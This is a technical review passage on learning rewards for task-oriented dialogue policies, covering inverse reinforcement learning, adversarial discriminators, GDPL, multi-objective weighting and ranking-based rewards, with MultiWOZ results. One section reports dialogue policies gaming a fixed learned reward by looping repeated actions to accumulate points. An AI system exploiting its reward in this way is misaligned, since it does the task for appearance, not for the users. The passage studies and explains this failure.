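IRL assumes that the expert already does well under some unknown reward function R. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, write this as a condition. In the same states, the expert's policy π* must earn at least as much reward on average as any other policy π:

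E[R | π*] ≥ E[R | π]

This condition is too easy to satisfy. A reward of zero for everything satisfies it, because every policy then earns the same. If one reward function fits, it still fits after we double every value or add the differences in potential described earlier.

A designer who has chosen the form of the reward still can't determine its exact weights from expert demonstrations. Suppose the reward is w points for success minus one per turn. An operator asks callers to confirm the price range when this raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.84, but skips another question that would raise it by only one percentage point. The first choice implies that w is at least 25, and the second that it is at most 100. Values of 30 and 90 both fit these choices but train different policies. Only the policy trained with 90 would ask a question that raises the chance of success by two percentage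 points.

Hussein, Begum and Petrik, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, call inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) ill-posed for partially observable Markov decision processes, so they reduce the problem to a fully observable one. Whatever the model, an IRL algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations from hidden operators

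Paek and Pieraccini's *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008) assessed how useful machine learning was to developers of commercial systems. El Asri and colleagues credit them with being the first to propose applying IRL to conversations between people, so that a system could learn to behave like a human operator.

Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*, used a Wizard-of-Oz set-up. According to El Asri and colleagues, the hidden operator chose the system's acts after receiving the user's words only as processed by speech recognition and language understanding, including any errors. An operator who hears the caller perfectly rarely needs to confirm anything, so the recordings would contain little evidence about when a confirmation is worth a turn. Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014), in *Dialogue Strategy Learning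 in Healthcare*, later learned a reward, the users' intents and a user model from healthcare dialogues.

Takanobu and colleagues also list a 2014 method by Lihong Li, He He and Jason Williams as a way of learning a reward, and describe it as supervised learning on expert dialogues. IRL can also model the user. El Asri and colleagues describe 2011 work that inferred a reward for users from their recorded behaviour. The resulting user simulator could change its strategy when the system changed, which a simulator that only copies recorded replies can't do.

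El Asri and colleagues object that Wizard-of-Oz sessions are expensive and that no human is an expert in some choices, such as the speaking style of their appointment service. Su and colleagues' doubts about operators working with poor speech recognition also apply. If an operator shows a driver 1,711 songs and the algorithm treats that as optimal, it will infer a reward for long lists.

The expense is less of a problem when many groups can share one collection. Most of the later work described here took its demonstrations from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 Wizard-of-Oz dialogues. But the early algorithms couldn't make much use of a collection that size. Takanobu and colleagues say that the linear programming method of Boularias and colleagues doesn't scale well to real applications. Many IRL algorithms also must run reinforcement learning repeatedly, because the only way to check a candidate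 reward is to train a policy on it and compare the result with the expert.

### A discriminator for whole dialogues

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, avoid these repeated runs by training the reward and the policy together. Their reward comes from a discriminator, a neural network that reads a finished dialogue d and outputs a number D(d) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

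E_demo[log D(d)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(d))]

which pushes D towards 1 for successful example dialogues and towards 0 for the policy's own. The policy gets D(d) at the end of each dialogue and no other reward, so it tries to hold dialogues that the discriminator can't distinguish from the examples.

Liu and Lane first trained the policy to imitate 1,612 recorded dialogues about restaurants. They then pretrained the discriminator on 500 successful dialogues and 500 random ones, drawn from the recordings and from conversations between the policy and a user simulator. The two networks then took turns training. The policy held 25 simulated dialogues and learned from the discriminator's scores, and the discriminator learned to score those dialogues lower than the successful examples.

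The method is meant to work without user ratings or known goals, but the experiment used known goals. A program selected the successful simulated dialogues by checking each one against the simulated user's goal. Liu and Lane acknowledge that this check is usually impossible with real users.

Liu and Lane compared the discriminator with two other rewards. The designed reward gave one point for each search constraint that the system had identified correctly by the end and, if all of them were correct, another point for each request it had handled. The oracle reward gave one point for a successful dialogue and nothing for a failure. After 6,000 simulated dialogues, the discriminator had improved the success rate by 7.4 per cent over the imitating policy, and the designed reward by 4.2 per cent. They treat the oracle as an upper bound, and the designed reward fell far short of it.

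This shows that a designed reward can be worse than a learned one, but the designed reward here was unusual. It gives two points to a system that gets the food and area right but the price wrong, even though the dialogue fails. The oracle, which set the upper limit, was also written by hand. Its formula is simpler and much closer to the standard hand-designed reward, without the turn penalty.

The discriminator was also fairly inaccurate, with the best version classifying 71 per cent of 1,000 simulated test dialogues correctly. It gave successful dialogues an average score of 0.59 and failed ones 0.27, so success raised the reward by about 0.32 points, compared with a full point under the oracle. Training was less stable than with the fixed rewards because the discriminator kept changing while the policy learned from it.

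With 100 successful examples, the discriminator's scores were no use for training a policy, and with 250 the success rate still didn't clearly improve. Policies became more likely to improve as Liu and Lane increased the number towards 1,000. They consider this restaurant task rather simple, so a service with more domains would probably need more examples.

Another problem arises as the policy improves, because some of the positive examples come from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. If the policy later finds an equally good way to handle a call, such as asking about price before food, its dialogues no longer resemble the examples. The discriminator then gives them low scores, and the policy learns to avoid that strategy.

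Liu and Lane address this by letting users approve some of the new dialogues. In their experiments, the system received positive feedback in 10 or 20 per cent of its conversations and added those dialogues to the positive examples, which raised the success rate. But this brings back the user ratings that the method was supposed to replace. Callers who report success out of politeness would also add failed calls to the positive examples, which could affect the reward for every later dialogue.

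### From maximum entropy to a reward for each turn

Takanobu and colleagues wanted to learn a reward for each action instead of one score per dialogue. Their method, Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL), starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which treats a reward function as a prediction of how often each dialogue will occur. The probability of a dialogue τ grows exponentially with its return R(τ):

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

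Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible dialogues, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A dialogue whose return is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The best reward function is the one that makes the recorded human dialogues most probable. This criterion removes much of the ambiguity. If every reward were zero, all dialogues would be equally common, which does not match the recordings, and doubling every reward changes the predicted frequencies. The model also allows for imperfect experts, since it makes bad dialogues less likely without ruling them out.

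Z is hard to calculate. In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) estimate that their version of the MultiWOZ task has about 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations of state and action, and a dialogue is a sequence of these. GDPL avoids the calculation by training the reward and the policy against each other.

The policy π tries to make its dialogues follow the distribution p. The usual measure of the mismatch between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it means maximising

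E_π[R(τ)] − log Z + H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when its behaviour is more varied. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. That leaves the expected return plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

The reward estimator has the opposite task. It tries to bring p closer to the human dialogues and move it away from the policy's. Leaving out terms that the estimator can't affect, it maximises

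E_human[log p(τ)] − E_π[log p(τ)]

Since log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z, the log Z terms in the two averages have opposite signs and cancel. The estimator therefore only has to give human dialogues higher returns than the policy's dialogues.

Takanobu and colleagues then replace the score for a whole dialogue with a network f(s, a) that scores each action in its state, and train it to maximise

E_human[f(s, a)] − E_π[f(s, a)]

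The bonus for variety divides into turns as well, because entropy is the average of −log π. The policy's reward for taking action a in state s is therefore

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

For example, suppose the estimator gives two actions in different states the same score of 1.2. If the policy chooses the first with probability 0.25, the reward is 1.2 + 1.39 = 2.59. If it chooses the second with probability 0.9, the reward is 1.2 + 0.11 = 1.31. The less probable action gets the higher reward, which makes the policy less likely to settle too early on one action.

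Even with the bonus, the policy still favors actions with higher scores. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between two actions with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. If it chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, the score plus bonus is about 1.51 for each, so the policy gains nothing by shifting towards either. The better action is then about 2.7 times as likely, as the maximum-entropy model requires for a difference of one point.

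In each round of training, the policy interacts with a user simulator. The estimator compares those dialogues with a sample of human ones and adjusts f, and the policy learns from the new rewards. Takanobu and colleagues also split f into a basic reward and a difference in potential between states, the form of shaping described earlier. The estimator doesn't need users' goals, but the simulator needs a goal to produce the user's side of each dialogue.

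### Results on MultiWOZ

Dialogues in MultiWOZ can combine several of seven domains, such as hotels, trains and restaurants, and the system can perform several dialogue acts in one turn. Takanobu and colleagues compared GDPL with three algorithms trained on the hand-designed reward of 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. One of them, PPO, adjusts the policy's parameters directly in small steps. GDPL also uses PPO to train its policy, so the two differ only in their reward. They also tested Liu and Lane's method. All the policies were first trained to imitate human dialogues and then trained with a simulator that followed hand-written rules.

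| Policy | Average turns | Bookings that match the user's constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MBCM, hand-designed reward | 2.99 | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| ACER, hand-designed reward | 10.49 | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| PPO, hand-designed reward | 9.83 | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Discriminator for whole dialogues | 12.47 | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| GDPL, all reward given at the end | 7.49 | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| GDPL with a discriminator's formula | 7.86 | 80.4% | 80.5% |
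| GDPL | 7.64 | 83.9% | 86.5% |
| Human operators | 7.37 | 95.3% | 75.0% |

GDPL succeeded far more often than PPO and needed about two fewer turns. In one pair of example dialogues, the user asks for a hotel's area. GDPL's policy answers that the hotel is in the centre, while PPO's repeats the hotel's name until the dialogue fails.

However, the hand-designed reward scores GDPL's policy much higher than PPO's, even though PPO was trained to maximise that reward. Ignoring the discount, PPO's dialogues average about 21 points (120 × 0.591 − 40 − 9.83) and GDPL's about 56. The hand-designed formula ranked these two policies correctly but was a poor training signal for finding the better one.

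The same calculation casts doubt on Takanobu and colleagues' explanation of why GP-MBCM ended its dialogues after three turns on average. They say the turn penalty led it to pack many acts into a few turns and fail. But its dialogues average about −8 points, and dialogues with PPO and ACER, which had the same reward, lasted about ten turns. The turn penalty may have pushed GP-MBCM in the wrong direction early in training, but a policy that maximised this reward wouldn't have behaved this way.

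Two rows in the table come from ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. When Takanobu and colleagues gave the sum of GDPL's turn rewards at the end of the dialogue, success fell by about 10 percentage points, so rewarding each turn helps. This version still beat PPO by 17 points, although both received informative rewards only at the end. More of GDPL's advantage therefore seems to come from what the estimator learned from human dialogues than from the timing of the reward. The other ablation replaced GDPL's direct training of f with the formula of an ordinary discriminator, which lowered success by 6 points.

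GDPL also beat the human operators, whose success rate was 75 per cent. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that the human users forgot some of their requests, which would have lowered the operators' success rate. The operators were better at bookings, meeting the user's constraints 95 per cent of the time compared with 84 per cent for GDPL.

The results were much worse with a second simulator, a neural network trained on recorded users. GDPL succeeded in 19.7 per cent of dialogues, compared with 18.6 for ACER, 18.3 for PPO and 16.4 for Liu and Lane's method. According to Takanobu and colleagues, this simulator often gave unreasonable replies, which would make it hard for any policy to learn. But GDPL's lead over PPO also shrank from 27 percentage points to 1.4, a difference that could easily be chance if they tested about 1,000 dialogues per policy, as they did with the first simulator. GDPL's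 large advantage depends on a user who behaves consistently, and neither simulator shows how it would do with real users.

Takanobu and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the policies. The workers read pairs of dialogues in which GDPL and another policy had each talked to the rule-based simulator about the same goal. Three workers judged each of 300 pairs, 100 for each rival policy. The table gives the number of pairs that GDPL won and lost, and the rest were draws.

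| Rival | Efficiency | Quality | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACER | 55 won, 20 lost | 44 won, 24 lost | 52 won, 18 lost |
| PPO | 74 won, 13 lost | 56 won, 18 lost | 59 won, 10 lost |
| Discriminator for whole dialogues | 69 won, 12 lost | 49 won, 26 lost | 61 won, 15 lost |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in quality against ACER. The judges confirm that the rise in measured success corresponds to dialogues that people prefer. But they only read the dialogues, so the test doesn't show how well the policy handles what people say to it.

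The learned reward also gave successful dialogues a higher average return (11.2) than failed ones (−71.6). In one example, the reward for a turn rose from −0.94 at the start, when the system had little information about what the user wanted, to 1.1 at the end, when it had booked a restaurant and found the right train.

### Why the estimator has to keep learning

Shimoyama and colleagues tried fitting f to the human dialogues once and then keeping it fixed. To do this, they removed the part of GDPL's objective that lowers the scores of the policy's own actions. f can then give a high score to everything humans did, and the policy can collect that score repeatedly. If every action found in the human data earns 2 points, a successful dialogue of seven turns earns 14, while one that repeats the same exchange up to the limit of 40 turns earns 80.

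The policies learned to repeat themselves. In one example, the user keeps asking for details of a restaurant and the system keeps asking whether the user would like to try it. Such loops became more common during training without the adversarial part and less common when it was included.

To explain this, Shimoyama and colleagues rewrite the estimator's objective as a sum over all combinations of state and action:

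Σ f(s, a) · (p_human(s, a) − p_π(s, a))

The sum grows if f rises where humans take an action more often than the policy does and falls where they take it less often. A policy stuck in a loop repeats the same action far more often than any human would, so that action's score falls until the policy no longer gains reward by looping.

But the same objective lowers the score of a good action if the policy uses it more often than humans do. If confirmations make up 2 per cent of human turns and 5 per cent of the policy's, training lowers their score, then raises it again if the policy overcorrects. The value of f is therefore partly a correction to the current policy, and developers should be careful about reusing a finished estimator to train or judge a different policy.

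Shimoyama and colleagues replaced the adversarial part with a rule. They trained the estimator once, to distinguish human state-action pairs from random ones, and then gave the policy a reward of −30,000 whenever it repeated a pair within a dialogue. All other pairs earned positive rewards, so that the policy wouldn't learn to cut dialogues short. This method achieved a higher success rate than GDPL over five training runs in simulation.

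Part of the difference came from a fault in GDPL. After the tenth of 50 rounds of training, its success rate fell because the policy increasingly told the simulated user that nothing matched its request, and the user then hung up. Shimoyama and colleagues regard this as mode collapse, a common failure of adversarial training in which a network produces only a few of the many patterns in its data. When they removed dialogues containing the "no match" reply from the human examples, the success rate didn't drop.

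The rule's success suggests that much of the benefit of adversarial training came from stopping the policy from repeating itself, which a designer can also do by hand. Combining the rule with adversarial training may be the practical choice, since it is easy to forbid repetition but hard to write down everything a good operator does. However, if the state doesn't record whether the caller heard an answer, the rule would also punish the system for properly repeating it.

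### Training the reward before the policy

In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already separated reward training from policy training in a different way. They point out that alternating between the two can get stuck in poor solutions and rules out algorithms such as the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and learns from stored dialogues.

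Li and colleagues still train two networks against each other, but neither is the policy. The discriminator's opponent is a generator that produces pairs of states and actions without interacting with a user or a simulator. Each state is a list of 392 zeros and ones, which is awkward for a network to generate, so another network, an autoencoder, first compresses it into 64 numbers. The discriminator is also trained on real states paired with the wrong action. Once it can distinguish both kinds of pair from human examples, they discard the generator and stop updating the discriminator.

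The policy's reward is then the hand-designed reward plus log D(s, a), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state-action pair came from a human. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the learned part is an extra turn penalty that depends on the action. Including the usual one-point penalty, the policy loses 1.1 points for a turn if D is 0.9 and 3.3 points if D is 0.1. This fixes one of the main faults of the ordinary turn penalty, which is that it is the same for every action. The policy also has no reason to loop, because it loses points even for the most human-like turn.

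On MultiWOZ, again with a rule-based simulator, the addition raised DQN's success rate from 87.0 to 98.5 per cent and shortened the average dialogue from 15.0 turns to 11.0. With a simpler autoencoder, the success rate was 95.3 per cent. PPO also improved, but by less. In the same experiments, GDPL's success rate levelled off at about 81 per cent, below the roughly 87 per cent that PPO reached with the hand-designed reward alone. Li and colleagues used a different set of actions from Takanobu and colleagues, which may partly explain this reversal.

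Li and colleagues also tested whether human dialogues are more useful as examples to copy or as evidence for a reward. Starting DQN with human examples and gradually removing them made early learning faster. With the hand-designed reward, this also raised final success from 87.0 to 90.6 per cent. But when the human examples stayed in the training data throughout, success fell to 74.1 per cent. Adding the reward learned with the simpler autoencoder raised it to 87.9 per cent. They suspect that the human examples limit how much the policy explores. A reward learned from the same dialogues doesn't impose this limit, because it can also score actions that the policy finds on its own.

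A fixed reward can sometimes be useful in a new domain. Li and colleagues described each action by its domain, its type and the detail it concerns, so asking for a hotel's price looks similar to asking for a restaurant's. They trained a discriminator without hotel dialogues, then used it to train a policy that had to handle hotels. This policy did better than one trained with only the hand-designed reward, but worse than one whose discriminator had been trained on every domain. A company adding a service could therefore start with demonstrations from its existing services.

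These gains don't remove the need to know users' goals, because the hand-designed part of the reward still depends on success.

### Separate rewards for domain, act and slot

Li and colleagues' discriminator gives each action a single score, which doesn't show what is wrong with it. Hou and colleagues use separate discriminators for the domain (such as trains), the act (such as booking) and the slot, or specific detail (such as a reference number). In their example, a system books a train in the first turn without asking the user to confirm. The domain is right, so the system should get some credit, but it should have given information before booking.

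The three discriminators output probabilities y_d, y_a and y_s, and each level counts only if the one above it is right:

R_d = y_d

R_a = y_a · σ(τ(R_d + b))

R_s = y_s · σ(τ(R_a + b))

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, τ sets how sharply it rises, and b sets where the rise occurs. If τ is 10 and b is −0.5, an act with a probability of 0.8 earns 0.79 when the domain reward is 0.9, but only 0.01 when it is 0.1. The policy therefore learns to choose the right domain first, which narrows down the 300 possible actions.

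Hou and colleagues tried two learned rewards, R_s alone and the average of all three rewards, and added each to the same hand-designed reward. Since the learned reward lies between 0 and 1, a turn that looks fully human receives almost no penalty, and one that looks wrong receives the usual one-point penalty. The table shows success rates on MultiWOZ, averaged over ten runs. "DQN with human start" begins with human examples and gradually removes them.

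| Reward | DQN | DQN with human start | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed only | 84.3% | 67.8% | 86.1% |
| With a single discriminator | 96.4% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| With the average of three levels | 98.1% | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| With the slot reward alone | 99.0% | 96.0% | 80.6% |

With DQN, the slot reward was the best of the four, and its policies reached their final performance after about 130,000 turns of training, roughly three times as fast as with the hand-designed reward. With PPO, it was the worst, and the average of the three levels gained less than two percentage points over the hand-designed reward. Hou and colleagues suggest that the slot reward is so close to all-or-nothing that it makes PPO's training unstable. A developer therefore has to consider the algorithm when choosing a learned reward.

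Hou and colleagues also tested the rewards directly on how well they separated 7,372 human combinations of state and action from the same number of false ones. Both combined rewards classified 87 per cent correctly, compared with 79 per cent for Li and colleagues' discriminator. But the domain discriminator scored 86 per cent on its own, while the act and slot discriminators scored 71 and 77 per cent. Hou and colleagues had made the false combinations by replacing the human's action with one from a different domain, so checking the domain was usually enough to spot them. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the reward can detect an action with the right domain but the wrong act, as when the system booked the train too early.

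## Combining several metrics into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, so a developer who cares about several metrics, such as success, dialogue length and estimated satisfaction, must decide how to combine them. Hou and colleagues had three scores for every action, and their results depended heavily on how they combined the scores.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the metrics apart for longer. The reward is a vector, a list with one entry for each metric:

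r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₘ)

A scalarisation function then turns the vector into one number. This is usually a weighted sum:

f(r, w) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

The standard hand-designed reward has this form, with one entry for success and another for length.

### Policies that no weights select

Some comparisons between policies don't need weights. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. No designer has a reason to prefer the dominated policy. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. A policy on the front can't be improved on one metric without getting worse on another.

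Suppose success and brevity are each scored from 0 to 1, and there are three policies: a thorough one that scores (1, 0), a brief one that scores (0, 1), and a balanced one that scores (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on success and 1 − w on brevity, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights ranks the balanced policy first.

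*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) uses the term "convex coverage set" for the part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can reach. On a graph of the two scores, these policies lie on the outer edge, and the balanced policy lies between them, where the front curves inward.

This limit matters less if the designer cares only about averages. A system could toss a coin before each call and follow either the thorough policy or the brief one. Its scores would average (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the balanced policy. But half the callers would have a very long call, and the other half a short one that fails.

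Other scalarisation functions, such as the minimum of the two scores, can select the balanced policy. The minimum is 0.4 for the balanced policy and 0 for the others. However, most algorithms build up the return turn by turn. If one turn earns (1, 0) and the next earns (0, 1), the minimum of the total is 1, but the minimums of the two turns add up to 0. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the algorithm weights the turns first or adds them first. Ultes and colleagues use a weighted sum in their work on reward balancing because their algorithm depends on this property.

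### Searching for the balance between success and length

Ultes and colleagues trained one policy to work with many sets of reward weights, rather than a new policy for each set, by making the weights an extra input to its value function, Q(b, a, w). Before each training dialogue, the program randomly picks weights for success and length. It uses those weights to calculate the dialogue's reward and update Q. Before weighting, success adds 40 points and each turn subtracts 2, so equal weights of 0.5 give the standard reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn.

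A Gaussian process, the kind of model that Su and colleagues used to predict success, estimates Q. Its kernel is

k = δ(a, a′) · (k_lin(b, b′) + k_lin(w, w′))

Here δ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. The other terms measure how similar the beliefs and the weights are.

Ultes and colleagues tested the policies with nine success weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, after 3,000 simulated dialogues in each domain at a 15 per cent error rate. Success rose with the weight and then levelled off. They chose a weight for each domain by hand, based on both success and dialogue length. They aimed for a point near where the success curve levelled off, but left a margin in case the curve was slightly wrong.

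They then rescaled the weights so that each turn subtracted one point. For example, a weight of 0.6 on success gives 24 points for a success and deducts 0.8 per turn, which rescales to 30 points for a success and a deduction of 1 per turn. They then trained ordinary policies on the chosen rewards and on the standard one, using 4,000 dialogues for each policy.

| Domain | Success, standard reward | Turns, standard reward | Chosen success reward | Success, chosen reward | Turns, chosen reward |
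|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 6.4 | 14 | 86.2% | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 8.1 | 30 | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 8.5 | 47 | 65.7% | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 8.0 | 30 | 69.4% | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 7.4 | 30 | 80.5% | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 7.5 | 47 | 54.6% | 8.7 |

All six differences in success are statistically significant. The success weights were 0.4 for Cambridge restaurants, 0.6 for Cambridge hotels and for televisions, and 0.7 for laptops. For San Francisco, the paper gives 0.6 for restaurants and 0.7 for hotels, which doesn't match the rewards in its results. The restaurant and hotel values are probably swapped in one of the two lists.

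As with laptops, the new policy scores higher under the standard reward in the other four domains where the success reward went up, though only barely for San Francisco restaurants. For televisions, the average rises from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

The search picked the wrong weight for Cambridge restaurants. When Ultes and colleagues later trained a separate policy for each weight, the success curve for this domain looked different, and they suspect the kernel is the cause. Because the kernel adds the terms for beliefs and weights, changing the weights shifts an action's value by the same amount in every belief state. The model can't learn, for example, that a higher weight on success should make confirming more valuable mainly when the system is unsure.

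The search took 3,000 training dialogues per domain, compared with 9,000 for nine separate policies, and the saving would grow with a finer set of weights. But it only shows the designer the likely results of each weighting. The designer still chooses the metrics and decides which point on the curves looks best, and callers have no say in how success is weighed against the number of turns.

### One policy for every user's weights

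Ultes and colleagues suggest that a system could keep using the multi-objective policy and adjust the weights to the user. Yang and colleagues developed a neural network for this purpose. Their example is a virtual assistant whose user may want a detailed weather report but only brief directions while driving.

For each action, their network outputs a separate expected return for each metric, given the state and the weights. To update these estimates after a practice turn, the algorithm adds the turn's reward vector to the best estimated return from the next state. Yang and colleagues search for that best return among the estimates for both the current weights and other weights, while an earlier method, which the paper calls scalarised, searches only those for the current weights.

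Suppose the current weights are 0.8 for success and 0.2 for length. Under these weights, the network predicts 12 points for success and −8 for length from the next state, a weighted total of 8. During training with equal weights, it has also learned a way to continue that earns 14 and −6. This totals 10 under the current weights, so the algorithm uses it for the update. Training for one kind of user can therefore improve the policy for another. Yang and colleagues prove that, in the exact version of the algorithm, repeated updates converge to the best achievable weighted return for every set of weights.

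They tested the method on the Cambridge restaurant service with simulated users, a 15 per cent error rate and 3,000 training dialogues. In 5,000 test dialogues, each user had randomly chosen weights, which were given to the system. The table compares two networks that take weights as input with three ordinary policies trained on fixed weights. Utility is the return calculated with the user's weights.

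| Policy | Success | Turns | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal weights | 88.2% | 8.9 | 2.13 |
| Fixed, 0.8 on success | 85.3% | 9.4 | 1.84 |
| Fixed, 0.8 on brevity | 87.6% | 7.4 | 2.53 |
| Any weights, scalarised method | 86.4% | 8.1 | 2.38 |
| Any weights, Yang and colleagues' method | 89.5% | 8.1 | 2.65 |

Both flexible policies succeeded more often when the user put more weight on success, while the fixed policies didn't adapt. Yang and colleagues' policy had the highest success rate whenever the weight on success was above 0.5. But its average utility was only 0.12 higher than the fixed policy trained mainly for brevity, and the paper reports a margin of ±0.22 on each average. On this task, a developer who knew nothing about users' preferences could have done almost as well by choosing the right fixed weights.

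The policy trained mainly for success had the lowest success rate and the longest dialogues in the table. Yang and colleagues suggest that success is hard to learn directly when the reward gives so little guidance at each turn. Ultes and colleagues had found that larger success rewards helped in most domains, though with a different algorithm. A weight affects how well a policy learns as well as what it is trained to do, so increasing the weight on success doesn't always raise the success rate.

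The network can also help infer weights that nobody has stated. The algorithm keeps the network fixed and searches for the weights that earn the most on a new task that gives only a single reward. In a simple game of choosing fruit with six nutrients, it put at least 75 per cent of the weight on the right nutrient within 15 attempts. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with five objectives and 100 attempts, it gave the right objective the largest weight in only three of five versions.

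Yang and colleagues didn't try this with dialogues. A telephone service would need the caller to score each attempt, and very few people would make 15 calls so that the system could learn their preferences. The method might work for a group of callers who want the same thing, but the system would then have to identify the group, as with Paek's types of user.

### Rewarding success and satisfaction together

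Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, used the same kind of multi-objective training to combine success with interaction quality (IQ), as estimated by the classifier trained on bus calls. Their reward is

R = w · 20S + (1 − w) · 5(iq − 1) − T

where w is the weight on success and T is the number of turns. A weight of 1 gives the standard reward, and a weight of 0 gives the earlier IQ reward. They also tried a gated version, which counts quality only if the call succeeds:

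R = S · [20w + 5(1 − w)(iq − 1)] − T

For example, with equal weights, a failed six-turn call with an IQ of 4 scores 1.5 points under the plain formula and −6 under the gated one. A successful six-turn call with an IQ of 2 scores 6.5 points under both.

Ultes and Maier trained five policies with each formula on 3,000 simulated dialogues about Cambridge restaurants. The table shows the average results for four of the eleven weights they tested.

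| Weight on success | Success, plain | Success, gated | Estimated IQ, plain | Estimated IQ, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 80% | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 85% | 2.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 88% | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 90% | 87% | 1.96 | 2.31 |

They chose 0.6 as a good compromise for both formulas. With the plain formula, this lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points compared with rewarding success alone, and raises estimated IQ by 0.38. Estimated IQ is still below the middle of the five-point scale.

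The gated formula led to higher estimated IQ, which Ultes and Maier suggest may be because it removes noise from failed dialogues. But the two formulas are identical when the weight is 1, and their results at that weight still differ by 3 percentage points of success and 0.35 points of IQ. Each policy trained on all the weights at once, so what it learned with other weights could have affected this result, as could chance. The five gated policies also varied widely at a weight of 0.6, with average IQs from 2.2 to 2.9. These differences make it hard to tell how much the gate itself helps at a weight of 0.6.

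To find out how the policies' behaviour had changed, Ultes and Maier gave them 252 artificial belief states. Across these states, they varied the probability of the system's best guess for one of food, area or price, and set the other two to complete certainty or complete ignorance. They recorded what each policy did in every state at every weight.

More weight on satisfaction led to more confirmations, many of them in states where policies with more weight on success asked an open question. For example, if the system tentatively recognises the word "expensive", a policy trained for satisfaction might ask whether the caller wants somewhere expensive, while one trained for success might ask for the price range again. The policies offered information in mostly the same states regardless of the weights. Policies at the two extreme weights chose the same action in 69 per cent of states.

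Ultes and Maier show that checking what the caller said increases a classifier's estimate of satisfaction. They conclude that it increases satisfaction itself, but they have evidence only for the estimate, and one of the classifier's inputs is whether the system is asking for confirmation. They planned a test with people but hadn't run one.

They also tested only one noise level, a 15 per cent error rate, with a simulated user who volunteered less information than usual. The IQ reward had lowered task success in some domains at this error rate and in others at 30 per cent, so it is uncertain whether a weight of 0.6 would work at higher error rates or for another service.

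### Learning a reward from rankings

Instead of choosing weights for a reward, a developer can rank whole dialogues and fit a reward that agrees with the ranking. This needs only the judgement that one dialogue is better than another. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the returns of two dialogues, J₁ and J₂, into the probability that the first is better:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(J₁) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂))

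Training adjusts the reward function to minimise the loss, −log P, for the dialogue that ranked higher. If both returns are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the higher-ranked dialogue's return is one point higher, P is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Because each return is the sum of the rewards for the dialogue's turns, training on rankings of whole dialogues also produces a reward for every turn.

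Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, extended this from pairs to longer lists, so that each training step uses more information. They tried two losses. RewardNet uses the scores behind the ranking. It converts both the scores and the returns into shares of their totals and makes the two sets of shares as similar as possible:

Loss = −Σᵢ (Sᵢ / Σₖ Sₖ) · log(Φ(Jᵢ) / Σₖ Φ(Jₖ))

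Φ is a function that keeps the order of the returns and makes them positive. If three dialogues score 100, 60 and 40, their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When Φ leaves the returns unchanged, returns of 5, 3 and 2 match these shares exactly.

RewardMLE uses only the order. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, picking the best dialogue from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

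P(ranking) = Πᵢ [Φ(Jᵢ) / Σₖ≥ᵢ Φ(Jₖ)]

With returns of 3, 2 and 1 and an exponential Φ, the probability of picking the right dialogue is 0.67 at the first choice and 0.73 at the second. The probability of the whole ranking is their product, 0.49, which training is meant to increase. Feng and colleagues expect this loss to be less sensitive to inaccurate scores, since a wrong score matters only if it changes the order.

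The ranking itself came from the Combined Score, a standard metric for MultiWOZ:

Combined = 0.5 · (Inform + Success) + BLEU

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable venue, and Success is the percentage in which it also supplies everything the user asked for. BLEU measures how closely the system's wording matches the human operator's. The learned reward is based on a hand-designed weighted sum of these metrics, in which one point of BLEU counts as much as 2 percentage points of Success. The algorithm learns to divide that score among turns and apply it to new replies. It also needs the user's goal as an input.

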